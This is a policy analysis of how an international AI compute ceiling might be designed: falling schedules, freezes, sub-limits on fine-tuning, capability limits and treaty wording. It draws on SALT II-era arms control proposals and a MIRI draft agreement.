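A ceiling makes a convenient planning target if it stays at one number for years and the agreement gives nobody a reason to stop short of it. The arms control agreements of the 1970s, and proposals to improve them, suggest several ways to change that. Each has drawbacks, and some would probably do little to discourage a buildup.

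### A ceiling that falls on a schedule

SALT II's ceiling was to fall from 2,400 delivery vehicles to 2,250, so planners in 1979 knew that any vehicles above 2,250 would soon exceed the limit. But the reduction was only 6 per cent and never became legally binding.

Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, wanted cuts like this to continue indefinitely. In a letter to Carter, reprinted in FAS's *SALT and General Seignious* (1979), he proposed that each country dismantle between 2 and 10 per cent of its remaining delivery vehicles every year and choose which ones to give up. At 5 per cent, a force of 2,100 would fall to about 1,260 after ten years. The two governments would have to agree on only one number, which the Senate would have to approve only once.

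In November 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee unanimously adopted a declaration by Senators George McGovern and John Chafee urging the president to seek yearly cuts in all of SALT II's ceilings and sub-ceilings. According to FAS's *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), McGovern thought a specific method was necessary because Congress's general request for reductions in 1972 had produced no result. The declaration was to be attached to the Senate's approval of SALT II, so it lapsed when the Senate did not vote on the treaty. Soviet interest is also doubtful. Carter had given Brezhnev specific suggestions at Vienna for the next round of talks and, according to the State Department's record, remarked that Brezhnev had not responded.

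A compute ceiling would have to fall much faster than Stone's. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the ceiling must drop by two-thirds a year just to keep the capability it allows constant. Suppose it starts at 10^27 FLOP and negotiators agree to divide it by three every year. After *t* years it is 10^27 / 3^*t* FLOP. The table shows the ceiling and how much compute it would take to match a training run at that level using the methods available at the start.

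| Time | Ceiling (FLOP) | Value in starting-year FLOP if efficiency triples yearly | Value if efficiency grows sixfold yearly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 8 × 10^27 |

This ceiling would be a poor target to build up to. A government that built a national AI site for training at the opening limit could use only 1/27 of that compute to train any one new model three years later. A developer that started below the opening limit, at 10^26 FLOP, and followed the historical trend of growing 4.1 times a year would reach 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and exceed the new limit.

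The main difficulty is choosing the rate. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly efficiency gain ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. If the true figure were sixtyfold, a training run at the third-year ceiling would be equivalent to one at 8,000 times the opening limit. Efficiency also varies between developers. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A schedule based on the industry average would be too loose for the most efficient developers.

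Progress is uneven over time as well. The best score on a capability index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The index partly reflects larger training runs, so it doesn't measure efficiency directly, but a schedule written in early 2024 might well have been too slow. The ceiling could also slow algorithmic progress, and so be too strict, because researchers need compute to test new methods, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes.

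A falling ceiling would also encourage developers to train the largest permitted model before the first cut. Under SALT II a country had to dismantle surplus missiles, but a model trained in the first year would remain in use unless the agreement prohibited it, and its owner could keep improving it with newer methods. Negotiators could prevent this by counting all the compute ever used to train a model against the current year's limit. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP could then receive no further training after the first year.

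Lower limits are also harder to enforce. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find computing sites with the equivalent of more than about 10,000 H100 chips but may miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a site of that size would need almost eight years to exceed 10^27 FLOP, but only about three and a half months to exceed 3.7 × 10^25. Keeping the ceiling high would not solve this problem, because better algorithms would make a hidden site more dangerous whatever the limit.

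### Who can change the ceiling, and when it ends

SALT II could be amended only if both countries agreed, so whichever side benefited from the headroom under the limits could block a reduction.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the most detailed procedure of the AI proposals that would let the limits fall later. The head of the agreement's technical body could change the compute limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

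This would allow a quick response to a sudden advance, which SALT II did not, but either country could still block a lasting reduction. Under a schedule, the ceiling would instead fall unless both countries agreed to hold it. They could meet every year to compare the assumed efficiency gain with the measured one. Stone's plan had reviews only every five years, which would be far too infrequent for AI, since a threefold yearly gain compounds to 243-fold in five years.

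An automatic schedule would be harder to negotiate than a fixed number, because each government would be accepting limits whose effects it couldn't foresee. A government might also sign expecting to withdraw before the cuts became painful. SALT II let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would reduce the need to keep lowering the ceiling. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a compute limit can't last without it. One reason is that a single invention can upset any schedule for lowering the ceiling. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary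 progress would.

An expiry date would keep a generous ceiling from becoming permanent, but it would also give developers a date to build towards. A protocol to SALT II barred both countries from deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea. Senator Charles Mathias, who supported the treaty, wrote in an article reprinted in FAS's *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves* (1979) that the protocol would expire before the United States could deploy its first cruise missile. He presented this as an advantage, because the Soviet Union would have to make concessions to extend the limits. Under a three-year compute ceiling, developers could similarly spend the three years building sites for runs they planned to start afterwards.

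Scher and colleagues would instead keep the restrictions until certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Countries would then have no fixed end date to build towards. But governments could disagree for years about whether they had met the conditions, and a country that was behind might suspect that the restrictions would never end.

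### Freezes at each party's present level

The same FAS newsletter criticized the Vladivostok negotiators for twice taking the higher of the two countries' figures (Soviet forces for the total, American plans for MIRVed missiles) and making it the limit for both. Equal limits set this way almost always leave one side room to grow, while a freeze at each side's present level leaves none.

Freezes worked fairly well in the 1970s on the weapons they covered, including heavy missiles. But resentment of the unequal freeze of 1972 led to Jackson's demand for equal numbers.

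China would have a similar complaint about a freeze on total computing capacity, which would leave the United States with about five times China's capacity if the known supercomputers are representative. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, including the one by Scher and colleagues, would cap the production of AI chips. Such a cap could preserve much of the present gap without setting different limits for each country. Scher and colleagues avoid unequal limits on training by applying the same low threshold to everyone.

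A freeze also requires an agreed starting count, which SALT II had for missiles and bombers but which doesn't exist for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it could attribute 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. A government could hide chips to keep them out of the freeze, or exaggerate its largest training run to get a higher limit.

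The most serious risk is a rush to build before the freeze begins. A company that expected a freeze would have a strong reason to order chips early, much as the United States hurried through large nuclear tests before the Threshold Test Ban took effect. Negotiators could base each country's limit on what it had before talks began, so that later purchases would not raise it. They could also borrow a clause from SALT II, which barred each side from having more weapons under construction than a normal building schedule required. Companies with half-finished sites would lose money under either rule and would probably lobby against the agreement.

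### Sub-limits on the most dangerous systems

A weakness of Stone's plan, which he partly acknowledged, was that a country could cut missiles and still add warheads. In his example of the first ten years of cuts, the United States would give up about 190 bombers, 450 single-warhead Minuteman missiles and 160 old submarine missiles, but keep all 550 MIRVed Minuteman missiles. If it then replaced those with the MX, he wrote, it would halve its land-based missile force and still double the number of warheads on it.

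A month later FAS suggested applying the yearly percentage separately to the total, to all MIRVed missiles and to MIRVed ICBMs. It also considered phasing out MIRVed ICBMs. In that case the overall limit would have to fall too, or the two countries might replace them with other missiles and bombers.

A sub-limit reduces a dangerous category only if it is set below existing plans, and a limit that low is hard to negotiate. Soviet leaders accepted a limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs, which fitted what they were already building, but refused Carter's proposed limit of 550.

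For AI, one candidate is fine-tuning, the further training that can give a finished model a dangerous skill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP many times before reaching 10^27. Scher and colleagues would limit training after the initial run to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their main limit, and apply this to every existing model. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list.

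Later training is difficult to define as a separate category. If its limit is lower, a developer can move the training it cares most about into the initial run, where the higher limit applies. Inspectors would have to examine the training data and code to notice this, and Scher and colleagues' draft would give them access to both.

### Limits on what a model can do

If an agreement also limited capabilities, a model could stay below the compute ceiling and still violate it. Developers already specify dangerous capabilities in advance and test for them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one kind of test, in which novices simulate the main steps in making a biological weapon, with and without access to a model. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. An agreement could prohibit any model that raised the success rate by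 more than a stated amount, however little compute its developer had used.

The Threshold Test Ban is a rough precedent, because it limited the yield of a nuclear explosion and left each country free to choose the bomb's design. Both countries observed the limit even though neither had ratified the treaty, as FAS noted in 1979. But an explosion has a single yield that outsiders can estimate from seismic waves, while a model's capabilities depend partly on how people use it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that users can get better results by having a model reason step by step or by choosing the best of many answers, neither of which adds to its training compute. A test that leaves out such methods may make a dangerous model look safe.

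Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they think nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. By the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the model exists and someone could steal it. Their draft partly deals with this by letting inspectors examine a model during training and pause the run if they find something worrying. A compute ceiling is still useful as a crude limit that applies before a model is trained.

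### Wording that forbids

The joint statement in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974) says that both sides "will be entitled to have" an agreed number of delivery vehicles. In the SALT II text published by the American Presidency Project, each party "undertakes to limit" its forces to a number "not to exceed 2,400". The SALT II wording gives an official less support for claiming that a country ought to have 2,400. But SALT II also used permissive language. It gave each side the right to choose its own mix of weapons and said that modernization and replacement "may be carried out".

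Wording seems to have had little effect on what the two countries built. The United States stayed below the 2,400 it was "entitled" to, while the Soviet Union built almost up to a sub-limit that it had only undertaken not to exceed. Still, wording a limit as a prohibition has little downside. The draft by Scher and colleagues does this for its upper limits, which commit each party to "ban and prohibit" larger training runs, though it also explicitly allows parties to carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval.

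A more useful clause would state that the ceiling gives no country a right to the chips needed to reach it. The United States could then keep its export controls without appearing to break the agreement. But if China wants an equal ceiling mainly as an argument against those controls, the clause would remove one of its reasons to sign.
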